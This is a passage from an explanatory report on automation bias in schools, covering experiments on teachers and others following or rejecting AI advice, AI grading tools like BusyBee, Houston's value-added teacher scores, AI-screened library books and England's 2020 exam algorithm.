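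Gaggle makes the largest claim, that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that the company designed the measure and keeps how its software works secret. Counting a life as saved requires knowing what would have happened without the alert. The six firearms are better evidence because anyone can verify that a gun is real, but they do not show that a shooting would have followed or that staff would have missed the guns without the software.

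The evidence that weapon detection in general prevents incidents is also weak. Seven Maryland districts told the Maryland Center for School Safety that their systems, which included metal detectors, had made schools safer, but the centre concluded that no definitive research shows a reduction in incidents. If the systems prevent little, *H* is much smaller than the full harm of a shooting, and there is less reason to respond to weak alerts.

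The cost of a false alarm, *C*, depends on how people respond to it. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* describes scanners at the entrances of 27 high schools in Baltimore City, a separate district. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert. Nearly all of these 4,200 alerts are for things like laptops and drink cans, and the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year. Looking inside a bag is a small intrusion, though 4,200 a day add up. At Kenwood, officers pointed guns at a boy. His grandfather says the boy is now in therapy and avoids the benches where it happened.

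The need for caution when software flags a possible gun does not justify acting quickly when it flags an essay. A lecturer who suspects cheating can take a week to talk to the student without losing anything, whereas a wrong accusation may do lasting damage.

Schools do have reason to fear a shooting, however. In February 2026 the school district in Montgomery County, Maryland, told families about a trial of another camera system, VOLT AI, and the next day a student at one of its high schools shot a classmate. The trial had not started, and that school was not among the three chosen for it, so the shooting does not show whether the technology works. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, VOLT AI's founder says that a mistake like Kenwood's would not happen with his product, because a person checks each alert before it goes to the school or the emergency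 services.

Baltimore County also had people checking alerts, but it notified the principal without waiting for their decision. Under VOLT AI's arrangement, the principal would never have received the Kenwood alert. But if the reviewer dismissed a real gun by mistake, nobody at the school would know to look for it.

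## Why do educators follow wrong advice or reject right advice?

People follow wrong advice mainly because the software's answer sways their own judgement, or because they stop checking. The reasons they reject right advice are less clear, but the usual explanations are overconfidence and distrust. Nearly all the experiments behind these explanations used students, recruiters or online volunteers, so they are better evidence of what could be happening in schools than of how often it happens.

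*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two ways of following a wrong recommendation. In "weak" automation bias, a person doesn't check easily available evidence that contradicts the software. In "strong" automation bias, the person knows about that evidence and follows the software anyway. Getting a teacher to read a student's essay can therefore correct only the weak form.

### Anchoring on the software's answer

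The usual explanation of anchoring is that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it until it seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so they tend to stop too soon. A teacher who starts from the software's score of 80 might lower it only to 78, although she would have given the same essay a 70 if she hadn't seen that score.

Her final grade is then a weighted average of her own grade and the software's, with the same weight of advice (0.8) as in the earlier example. Giving the software some weight is sensible. If she and the software are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5, which gives a grade of 75. A weight of 0.8 would be right only if the software's typical error were half the size of hers. Anchoring means giving the software more weight than its accuracy justifies.

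Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, built a similar model for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a student will pass a course:

**Odds of passing** = (student's record)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The first two terms measure how many times more likely the record, or the AI's prediction, would be for a student who passes than for one who fails. An unbiased person weighs everything correctly, so all three exponents are 1. In anchoring, β is above 1.

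Suppose a student's record is four times as common among students who pass as among those who fail. The AI predicts that she will fail, which it does three times as often for students who fail as for those who pass. If passing and failing are equally common, her odds of passing are 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, and an unbiased teacher predicts a pass. With β = 2, the factor of 1/3 from the AI's prediction is squared, so the teacher puts the odds at 4 × 1/9 = 0.44 and predicts a fail from the same information.

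### Does more time weaken the anchor?

Rastogi and colleagues tested this on 47 American online workers, not teachers. The participants used ten facts about each student, such as absences, past failures and the parents' education, to predict whether the student would pass. They practised on 15 students, then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

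Participants had between 10 and 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the trend of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds.

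A second experiment, with 479 people, included a group that never saw the AI's predictions. The researchers trained the AI on seven facts but showed participants ten, to imitate a person who has information the AI lacks. The table covers the students for whom the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

| What participants had | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.8% |
| About 18 seconds, with the AI's prediction | 36.4% |
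| 25 seconds, with the AI's prediction | 37.5% |
| 25 seconds, with the AI's prediction and a notice that its confidence was low | 43.8% |

Seeing the wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, even when they had as much time as the group without AI. The Greek grading experiment lacked this comparison, which shows that a suggestion can cause mistakes people would not have made alone. Extra time by itself barely helped. The notice seems to have helped more, but participants who received it still did far worse than those who never saw the prediction.

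Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, because the AI's correct predictions helped about as much as its incorrect ones hurt. The experiment therefore shows that people anchored on the AI's errors, but not that they would be better off without the AI.

Another problem with calling all of this anchoring is that the researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate, but it was correct for only 60% of the students in the second experiment. Participants who believed the 85% figure had good reason to rely on the AI, so the results mix anchoring with misplaced trust. The two may also be mixed in schools, where beliefs about the grader, such as the idea that a harsh one must be competent, could add to the anchoring effect.

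### Why check software that is usually right?

As grading software improves, teachers who check its grades find fewer errors for the time they spend. Suppose a teacher takes five minutes to check a grade and always catches an error if there is one. If one grade in four is wrong, she finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If one in 50 is wrong, she finds one about every four hours. She may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else, and the few remaining errors then go into the gradebook.

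*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, presents a formal model in which better software can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 point and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worth the effort, and every final decision is right. If the AI is wrong only 15% of the time, checking loses more points than it gains, so nobody checks and 15% of final decisions are wrong. The result assumes that a person who checks always finds the right answer.

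Dell'Acqua then ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He compared their choices with the candidates' actual scores on an international skills test. He randomly assigned recruiters to one of three AI assistants or to none, and told those with an assistant how accurate it was. The figures below cover the last 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each figure for recruiters with AI is the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's adjusted effect.

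| Recruiters' AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Always right | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs did worse because they "fell asleep". But the gap in accuracy is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). His conclusion rests on a second measure, which also includes how confident recruiters were in each choice and showed a gap of about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, at the edge of statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate. He also notes that the instructions used slightly different words of praise for the two AIs, and that this wording might have mattered more than the percentages.

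The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, but the difference came from the weaker AI, which led recruiters to spend ten more seconds on each application. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. For schools, this would suggest that staff look harder when they know the software is often wrong, not that good software makes them look less than they would without it.

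*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives better evidence that people stop looking. It describes a flight simulation in which 80 undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The aid failed to mention six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18.

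The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. The experimenters had told them that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate, so students could have caught each error by glancing at the gauges. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time. Like the Greek teachers, they could have a fairly low opinion of a system and still follow its mistakes.

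Yet students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of 100 compared with 84 for students without it. A counsellor with an early warning system could likewise help more students than before while missing some she would once have noticed by reading the attendance list herself.

### Do overworked teachers rely on AI more?

There is little direct evidence on why educators follow wrong advice or reject right advice. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, by Wang, Ni and colleagues, summarises a 2025 study by Abdullah and colleagues, which found that university instructors with a higher cognitive load (the mental demands on them) relied more on AI. Instructors with an intuitive decision-making style also relied on it more, and those with a rational style relied on it less.

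This is a correlation, so the cause could run in either direction. Overloaded instructors may turn to AI for relief, or using AI may add to their load because they have to write prompts and check the answers. Greater reliance also isn't necessarily over-reliance.

The experiments on time are only a partial substitute. Rastogi and colleagues found a benefit from extra time in their first experiment and almost none in the second. The amount of extra time needed also depends on the task. Spending 15 more seconds on each of 150 risk scores adds less than 40 minutes, while spending five more minutes on each of 150 essays adds 12.5 hours.

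A school also cannot assume that software will free the attention needed to check it. Students in Skitka's study rated the simulation as equally difficult with and without the aid, and those with the aid were no better at keeping the target centred.

### Does being accountable make people check?

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for evidence first. Software can weaken that reason if the decision no longer feels like their own. Writing mainly about military systems, Cummings argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computers make users feel less responsible.

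The main experiments on accountability come from the aviation researchers who first studied automation bias. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported benefits from a sense of accountability in studies of two populations. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

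In the 1998 flight-simulator study, however, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Experienced teachers might respond like the pilots, since many already feel answerable for their students' grades.

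What people are accountable for probably affects how readily they defer to software. If a principal checks only whether grades are in by Friday, a teacher has good reason to accept the software's grades quickly. If the principal instead asks her to explain five grades chosen at random, she has a reason to read the essays. But if she has to justify a grade only when she overrides the software, she has a reason to defer to it.

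### Why do people reject right advice?

Some people reject even perfect advice. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, let them confirm this in eight practice rounds, and paid a bonus for accuracy. They still went against the AI about 15% of the time, and were wrong every time they did. The AI raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for more experienced recruiters and 17 for less experienced ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

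Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI also rejected good advice. Their accuracy was 74.4%, so about 26% of their decisions were wrong. The AI's errors can account for at most 15 of those 26 percentage points. The remaining errors must have come from recruiters overriding correct recommendations, which they did for at least 12% of the AI's correct recommendations.

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to teaching. It involved 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read what a tutor had said to a student who had just solved a maths problem and judged whether it was effective praise. Effective praise names what the student did and credits effort, so "good job" does not count. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had decided the correct answers beforehand.

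Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 20 in each of four setups that showed labels from GPT-4, a 2023 language model. In each set of 20 with AI, 16 labels were right and four were wrong. The table shows mistakes per 20 responses, converted from the published rates, for the set without AI and the set with labels but no explanations.

| | Mistakes where the AI was right (16 responses) | Mistakes where the AI was wrong (4 responses) | Total |
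|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors without AI | 4.0 | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| Tutors with AI | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Others without AI | 3.6 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Others with AI | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| AI alone | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The AI labels caused both groups to make more mistakes when the labels were wrong and fewer when they were right. Neither group was as accurate as the AI alone. Tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than the others did, but also more of the right ones (21%, compared with 13%). Because right labels were four times as common as wrong ones, rejecting more of both lowered the tutors' accuracy overall, as it did for the invented Teacher B.

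Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise, in which experts trust themselves too much and novices benefit from following the AI. However, the tutors did no better than the others when working without AI, so they may not have been experts at this task. They were also 22 years old on average, while the others averaged 39. Differences in age or in how the researchers recruited the two groups could explain the result just as well as tutoring experience.

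The tutors may have been confident in their training or sceptical of AI, and the experiment did not separate the two. It also does not show algorithm aversion, because nobody received the same labels from a person. When the AI gave written explanations, tutors rejected right labels less often but accepted wrong ones more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Do teachers help familiar students instead of flagged ones?

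NC State's *Teachers Tend to Help the Same Kids Repeatedly* (2026), on a study of AI tutoring software, reported that teachers were more likely to help students they had helped before, "even after considering who is engaged and disengaged". The full paper does not show that teachers passed over students whom the software had flagged, so the study does not establish that they ignored the software.

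*Sticky Help, Bounded Effects* (Jin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 339 students in 14 American maths classes that used MATHia, a program that provides practice problems and hints. Teachers could follow students' progress on a dashboard and press a button to record that they had helped someone. Teachers recorded help in 6.8% of class sessions for students they had helped before, and in 2.6% for students they had not.

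Earlier help multiplied the odds of more help by 1.32, after adjustment for idleness, class and other differences. Idle time also strongly predicted help, with an odds ratio of 2.74, though the two ratios may use different units and so don't show which factor mattered more. Teachers were responding to students who had stopped working as well as returning to those they had already helped.

The nearest thing to neglect was that students who had been idle in one session were slightly less likely to get help in the next. A teacher might have forgotten about them, or might have looked at who was idle that day instead.

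Returning to the same students isn't necessarily under-reliance either, because they may be the ones who need the most help. Teachers did turn away from students who had recently mastered new skills, which suggests they were paying attention to progress. The records do not show who needed a visit, and they include only the help that teachers remembered to log.

### Is it rational to defer to software that is more accurate?

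People sometimes do better by accepting every AI recommendation than by judging each one themselves. If Chen's participants had accepted every AI label, they would have made four mistakes in 20 instead of five or six. Collins makes the same point about Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who could have reached 85% accuracy by accepting every recommendation from the better of the imperfect AIs. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks like theirs rather than try to keep them alert.

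Disagreement alone is a poor reason for a teacher to override software that is more accurate than she is. Suppose the software is right about 85% of yes-or-no questions, the teacher is right about 72%, and their errors are independent. The software is right and the teacher wrong in 0.85 × 0.28 = 23.8% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.15 × 0.72 = 10.8%, so when they disagree, the software is right about 69% of the time. If the teacher has nothing else to go on, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should accept the software's answer every time.

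That argument does not excuse the Greek teachers or Skitka's students. The teachers could work out the fair grade from a checklist, and the students had gauges that were never wrong. Software may be more accurate than an unaided guess but less accurate than other evidence on the same screen.

The assumption that people and AI err independently often fails too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, tutors working without AI misjudged about 25% of the responses that the AI judged correctly and about 52% of those it misjudged. Some responses were hard for everybody. At these rates, a tutor and the AI would have been wrong about 15% of the time when they agreed, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who never saw the AI's predictions made the same mistake as the AI in 70% of the cases where it was confident and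 wrong.

Agreement between a teacher and an AI is weaker evidence that both are right than it seems, but people may treat it as strong. Wang and colleagues asked 59 trainee teachers to predict students' results with an AI's help, and didn't tell them whose predictions were right. The trainees trusted the AI much more when it agreed with them. A teacher who tends to make the same mistakes as the software would therefore find it especially trustworthy when both are wrong.

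Errors can also be correlated across classrooms. Suppose five teachers each have an independent 20% chance of badly misjudging a student's writing. The chance that all five misjudge the same student is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five defer to the same software, and it misjudges one student in five because of how they write, those students get a wrong grade in every subject. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but with shared software the errors fall repeatedly on the same students.

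To decide when to defer, a teacher also needs to know how accurate the software is for her own students. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, participants heard that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right only 66.5% of the time on its full set of test data. A teacher who is right 75% of the time on her own would make fewer errors by deferring to a system that is 85% accurate, but more by deferring to one that is 66.5% accurate. She can't tell which she has from a single class, because the sample is too small. If she checks 30 outputs and finds 24 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 91%.

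Finally, the teacher may have information that is missing from the software's data. Suppose an early warning system flags a student who missed six weeks of school. Her teacher knows that the student was recovering from surgery, kept up with the work at home and is now back every day. Most students who miss six weeks have not had surgery, so the software's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for this student, and the teacher should give her own prediction more weight.

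People can have useful information and still fail to use it. Participants in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues could see three facts that the AI lacked, but when the AI was wrong and uncertain, they still did much worse after seeing its answer. Educators can also make the opposite mistake of treating every hunch as special knowledge. A student's surgery is a specific fact, missing from the software's data, that changes what the student's absences mean. But a teacher's general sense that a student "will be fine" may come from the same attendance and grades that the software has already counted.

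## How does authority pass to software unnoticed?

A teacher can approve every grade herself and still have little influence over them if other people have already chosen what the software looks for, which cases reach her and what the form contains when she opens it. Each of these choices saves time, and nobody has to decide to hand the grading over to a machine.

Formal authority belongs to whoever may approve or refuse a recommendation. Changing only the recommendation would show how much the software determines. If a teacher would give an essay 80 when the software suggests 80, but give the same essay 70 when it suggests 70, then the software determines the grade, even though her name is next to it.

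### From the vendor's settings to the teacher's click

Someone has to choose a threshold before software can flag a student, and a rubric before it can grade an essay. Wisconsin set the default threshold for dropout warnings, which meant many counsellors never chose one. When a company sets the threshold, the school may not know enough to object. In *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says there is "always an asymmetry" between what providers and districts know.

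Teachers have more say over the standard in BusyBee, a grading assistant that Agilix Labs builds into its online learning platform, Buzz. BusyBee bases its grades on the assignment and any rubric attached to it. But the rubric may come with a purchased course, since Buzz's customers include curriculum publishers. Agilix also writes the prompts that turn the rubric into a grade.

An administrator can turn BusyBee on for many courses with one switch. It then drafts a score and a comment for each eligible piece of work, usually within an hour of the student submitting it, without the teacher asking.

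Software can also determine which cases a person sees. BusyBee's drafts appear in the teacher's ordinary list of work to grade, but a low risk score can keep a student off a counsellor's list altogether. Suppose a counsellor in a school of 1,000 students reviews the 50 with the highest risk scores and rejects 10 of the flags. She has changed the outcome for only 1% of students, even though her override rate of 20% looks like vigorous checking. The ranking alone determined the outcome for the 950 she didn't review.

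BusyBee saves its score and comment as a draft in the fields where the teacher would otherwise type her own. SchoolsPLP's *Teacher BusyBee AI Tools* tells teachers to click "Submit" if they accept the suggestions, or to delete and replace the score or comment first if they disagree. This is concurrent review, so a teacher who wants to form her own opinion has to grade the work before the draft arrives or avoid looking at the draft.

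The extra effort of disagreeing adds up. Suppose that, after reading the work, a teacher needs 5 seconds to approve a draft and 65 to correct one. With 150 submissions, she could approve every draft in 12.5 minutes, but correcting 60 of them would bring the total to 72.5 minutes. The difference grows if the school requires a written reason for overrides but not approvals. A tired teacher may approve drafts she doubts to save that hour, even if she doesn't particularly trust the software.

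Finally, the record can make an approved suggestion look like the teacher's own judgement. A sparkle icon marks BusyBee's suggestions in the gradebook, but it disappears when the teacher edits or submits the grade. Although the score history still shows where BusyBee made a suggestion, a principal who looks only at the gradebook cannot tell whether the teacher worked out a grade herself or approved a suggestion without reading it.

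### Are BusyBee's grades better, or are teachers checking less?

Agilix Labs (2026) reports that teachers approved BusyBee's suggested grades without edits 48% of the time at launch and 63% a year later, across 3 million submissions from school students. The company calls this a sign of growing trust. These are the vendor's own figures, and its announcements give different starting rates. Agilix Labs (2025) put the rate at 59%, up 16 points from the previous year, implying a starting rate of 43%. Another Agilix post described a rise from 41% to 59% in seven months. Some announcements refer to scores and others to feedback, so the figures may measure different things.

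Agilix Labs' *What Three Million Graded Submissions Taught Us About Trust* (2026) attributes the rise in approval to better software. It reports that approval reached 57% after the company improved its prompts and 63% after it updated the underlying AI models. This explanation is plausible, but the post contains no data on how many grades were right.

The same rise could come from better drafts or weaker checking. The invented figures below are for 100 drafts and assume that teachers approve every correct draft.

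| | Wrong drafts | Wrong drafts corrected | Wrong drafts approved | All drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 60 | 52 | 8 | 48 |
| A year later, if the drafts improved | 40 | 37 | 3 | 63 |
| A year later, if checking weakened | 60 | 37 | 23 | 63 |

Students get fewer wrong grades than before in one case and almost three times as many in the other. To tell the two cases apart, Agilix could ask independent markers to grade a random sample of submissions from each period without seeing the drafts. That would show how many drafts were wrong and how many of those the teachers approved.

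The company's logs could provide weaker evidence. If the updates caused the rise, approval should have jumped when they arrived, among both new and long-standing users. If habit caused it, approval should have crept up between updates as each teacher gained experience. The average could also have risen because teachers who disliked the drafts stopped using the tool. A jump after an update would not prove that the grades had become more accurate, because the newer model might only have written more convincing comments.

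Time savings are just as ambiguous. Agilix says that grading time fell by 80% at one online school, eLearning Academy. A submission that used to take five minutes would now take one. That could be enough time to read a short answer and approve a comment that the teacher no longer has to write, but not to read a long essay. Across its platform, the company estimated that it saved 75,000 hours on 3 million submissions and later 150,000 hours on 6 million. Both estimates work out at 1.5 minutes per submission, which suggests that the company multiplied the number of submissions by a fixed allowance instead of timing teachers.

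The later estimate comes from Agilix Labs' *Six Million Graded Submissions, 150,000 Teacher Hours Returned* (2026), which reports that 84% of submissions graded with BusyBee received a written comment, compared with 29% of those graded without it. It gives no approval rate. The extra comments may well help students, but the company describes the increase as teachers writing more feedback, when some teachers may only have approved it.

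Another company has acknowledged the risk of careless approval. A spokesman for CoGrader, a commercial grading tool that shares its name with the research tool described earlier, told Edutopia that he regularly urges teachers to read the comments carefully instead of quickly clicking "approve". He presumably does so because some teachers approve too quickly, but his statement does not show how common the habit is.

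### How did a statistical model enter decisions about Houston teachers' jobs?

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district used "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher raises students' test results, to help decide which teachers to keep. The scores came from EVAAS, a statistical model sold by the software company SAS. EVAAS was not generative AI, but the people who used its scores could not check them either.

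The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out how the system worked. EVAAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average for the same grade or course. The software then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty:

**Teacher Gain Index** = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

A teacher with an EVAAS score of −4.2 and a standard error of 2 had an index of −2.1, which put her in the lowest of five categories, "well below" expected growth. An expert for the teachers testified that indexes of −2.01 and −1.99 were not meaningfully different, although the first was rated "well below" and the second "below".

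SAS treated its calculations as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores. It also told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual teacher's score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

District policy then gave people reasons to follow the scores. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It defined "ineffective" by the scores and evaluated principals partly on whether the district met the goal. A principal who doubted a score could still defend the teacher, but doing so could hurt the principal's own evaluation.

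The district fell far short of its goal. Only 20% to 25% of teachers rated ineffective left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014, so a low score threatened a teacher's job but did not decide the outcome in most cases.

### What did the court decide in 2017?

The teachers' union and nine teachers sued. They argued, among other things, that the district was violating their right to due process, because a teacher who could not check her score could not show that it was wrong. The district replied that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could consider or disregard. Judge Stephen Smith wrote that it "beggars belief" that any hearing officer could freely disregard the score the district used to identify ineffective teachers.

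Smith relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not have the samples retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. He thought the Houston teachers had a stronger argument in one respect, because drug testing is a well-established procedure, while experts still disputed whether value-added scores measured teachers' effectiveness.

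The judge did not find that the scores were wrong or that districts may not use them. The district had asked him to reject all the claims without a trial. He let the claim about procedure go forward but rejected the others, including a claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. He wrote that the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results.

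The two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the national union, the settlement effectively ended the use of value-added scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor that could meet the court's standards.

### Why did principals change their own ratings?

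Houston's principals also rated teachers by observing lessons, which should have provided a check on the scores. But the observations provide no check if principals change their ratings to match the scores. The teachers alleged that the district required this. The district denied it, and the judge did not resolve the dispute.

For *Houston, We Have a Problem* (2014), Clarin Collins used a 2012 survey of 882 teachers who taught subjects that the value-added model could score. (The article uses a pseudonym for the district, but her dissertation identifies it as Houston.) Of these teachers, 58% said that their value-added scores and observation ratings did not usually match. In 41 of 340 written explanations, teachers described principals changing observation ratings to match the scores.

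Ratings changed in both directions. One teacher had high ratings until she received a low value-added score. The school then lowered her ratings and put her on an improvement plan. Another teacher blamed her poor rating on an assistant principal's dislike of her. After her students' results came in, her rating rose to "exceeds expectations", so the score may have corrected for an unfair boss.

At most 27% of eligible teachers answered the survey, and those with a grievance may have been the most willing to reply. The survey also records what teachers believed about their principals. The many mismatches show that plenty of principals did not adjust their ratings to match. Still, some principals gave a similar account. The National Education Policy Center summarises an earlier study of the same district, Amrein-Beardsley and Collins's *The SAS Education Value-Added Assessment System (SAS® EVAAS®)*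 (2012), as finding that principals reported pressure to adjust their ratings.

Even a few such changes matter, because they give the score more weight than the rules allow. In 2014–15 student performance counted for 30% of a Houston teacher's appraisal, instructional practice for 50% and professional expectations for 20%. Suppose a teacher gets 1 out of 4 for student performance, based entirely on her value-added score, and 3 out of 4 for each of the others:

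Overall rating = 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.4

If the principal lowers the rating for instructional practice to 1 to match, the overall rating falls to 1.4. The score has then determined 80% of the appraisal, although its weight on the form is still 30%. Anyone who reads the form later will also see that the two measures agree and may think each confirms the other.

A principal who changes a rating to match a score is not necessarily showing automation bias. She might believe the score, be doing what her superiors expect, or want to avoid an argument.

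### Why did Mason City ask ChatGPT about library books?

In 2023 Iowa passed a law barring school libraries from holding books that depict sex acts. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent in Mason City, told a local newspaper that it was "simply not feasible" to read every book, according to The Independent's *Iowa school district banned books based on ChatGPT's advice*. A blunter explanation, "We have more important things to do," appears in Hagy's (2023) *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books*.

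The district started with lists of books often challenged elsewhere and narrowed them to those challenged for sexual content. Exman then entered about 50 titles into ChatGPT, according to *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023). Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* reports that the district asked whether each book contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". The district removed 19 books, including Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and stored them while it waited for clearer guidance from the state.

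The district did not hide any of this, and the standard came from the law, not from ChatGPT. But distant critics had more influence than the district's account suggests, because their complaints had put books on the lists. The district asked ChatGPT only about challenged books, so an unchallenged book could violate the law and stay on the shelf.

The time needed to read every book also does not explain why the district relied on ChatGPT for the final 19. At eight hours per book, reading them would have taken 152 hours, or one book each for 19 members of staff. Exman called the procedure "defensible", but a district can defend having asked the same question about every book even if some of the answers were wrong.

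### Later cases in Texas and England

Some Texas districts have built a similar arrangement into routine purchasing. A 2025 state law requires school boards to approve all library purchases. *Texas Schools are Using AI to Screen Library Books* (Price, 2025) quotes part of a newspaper report that Pearland and several other districts use AI to help them comply. Some hire a company called Bookmarked to screen books. The board still votes on purchases, but it may never consider a title that staff dropped after the AI flagged it. Rachael Welsh, a high school librarian, acknowledged in the report that librarians cannot read everything either, though they have training and published reviews to guide them.

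In August 2026 Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, threatened the funding of districts that kept books on a list compiled by an activist group. *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), an American Library Association post, calls this list of 2,266 titles "primarily AI-generated" but does not explain how it was made. Patrick later said he had not meant to include books about the Holocaust, several of which were on the list, according to The Times of Israel's *After outcry, Texas lieutenant governor says schools should teach ‘Night’* (2026). He may have promoted the list without reading it, but he had first defended keeping one of these books, Elie Wiesel's *Night*, out of middle schools, so he may instead have changed his position after the criticism.

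Stroshane also argues that whoever writes the prompt shapes the answer. When he asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books on the list, it produced a case for keeping even those Patrick most disliked. He describes his question as based on an objective legal standard, but asking for a book's merits assumes that it has some. His test is therefore better evidence for his point about prompts than for his conclusion about the books.

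At a secondary school in Salford, England, AI supplied the reasons for listing books as possibly inappropriate. Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026) reproduces the school's list of 193 titles and quotes a document in which the school admits that AI wrote the categories but calls them "broadly accurate". The reason given for one novel, *The Notebook*, was "romantic drama about enduring love and memory loss", which describes the plot without identifying anything unsuitable for teenagers.

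Elliott reports in *Librarian 'gobsmacked' after school uses AI to remove 200 books from shelves* that staff used AI to earmark the books. The documents Index quotes show only that AI wrote the reasons, and they describe the school's safeguarding lead as removing books. According to The Mill's *Revealed*, the school said it did not recognise the librarian's version of events. The school says it returned most of the books after sorting them by age and removed only a very small number.

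### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones*, a 2019 article by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that automation usually flew for them. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

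A teacher who approves AI-drafted grades could end up in the same position. Agilix's president says of BusyBee that "the teacher owns every word". That rule is sensible if the teacher has time to read what she approves. But an administrator could turn the tool on, raise her load from 100 students to 200 because grading is now faster, and expect grades the next day. If a parent then complains about a wrong grade, the record shows that the teacher approved it, but not who set her workload or wrote the prompt that produced the mistake.

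The idea can also excuse too much. A teacher who has a clear rubric and plenty of time, and still approves grades without reading the work, deserves some of the blame. Blame should depend on whether she had a realistic chance to catch the error.

The Salford librarian's case differs from the failure of an automated system that Elish describes, because the complaint against her concerned the books she had stocked, not a mistake by the AI. She faced a disciplinary investigation and resigned. According to Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026), the local authority then upheld the complaint that she had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. She says her line manager approved every purchase, so she may have taken the blame for choices that others shared.

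### Why did everyone notice England's exam algorithm?

In 2020 the pandemic closed English schools and the government cancelled exams. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a statistical model to bring grades into line with each school's past results. Except in small classes, the model replaced the teachers' grades but kept their rankings.

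When the A-level results came out in August, about 39% of grades were lower than teachers had proposed. Students protested, and within days the government let them keep their teachers' grades wherever those were higher.

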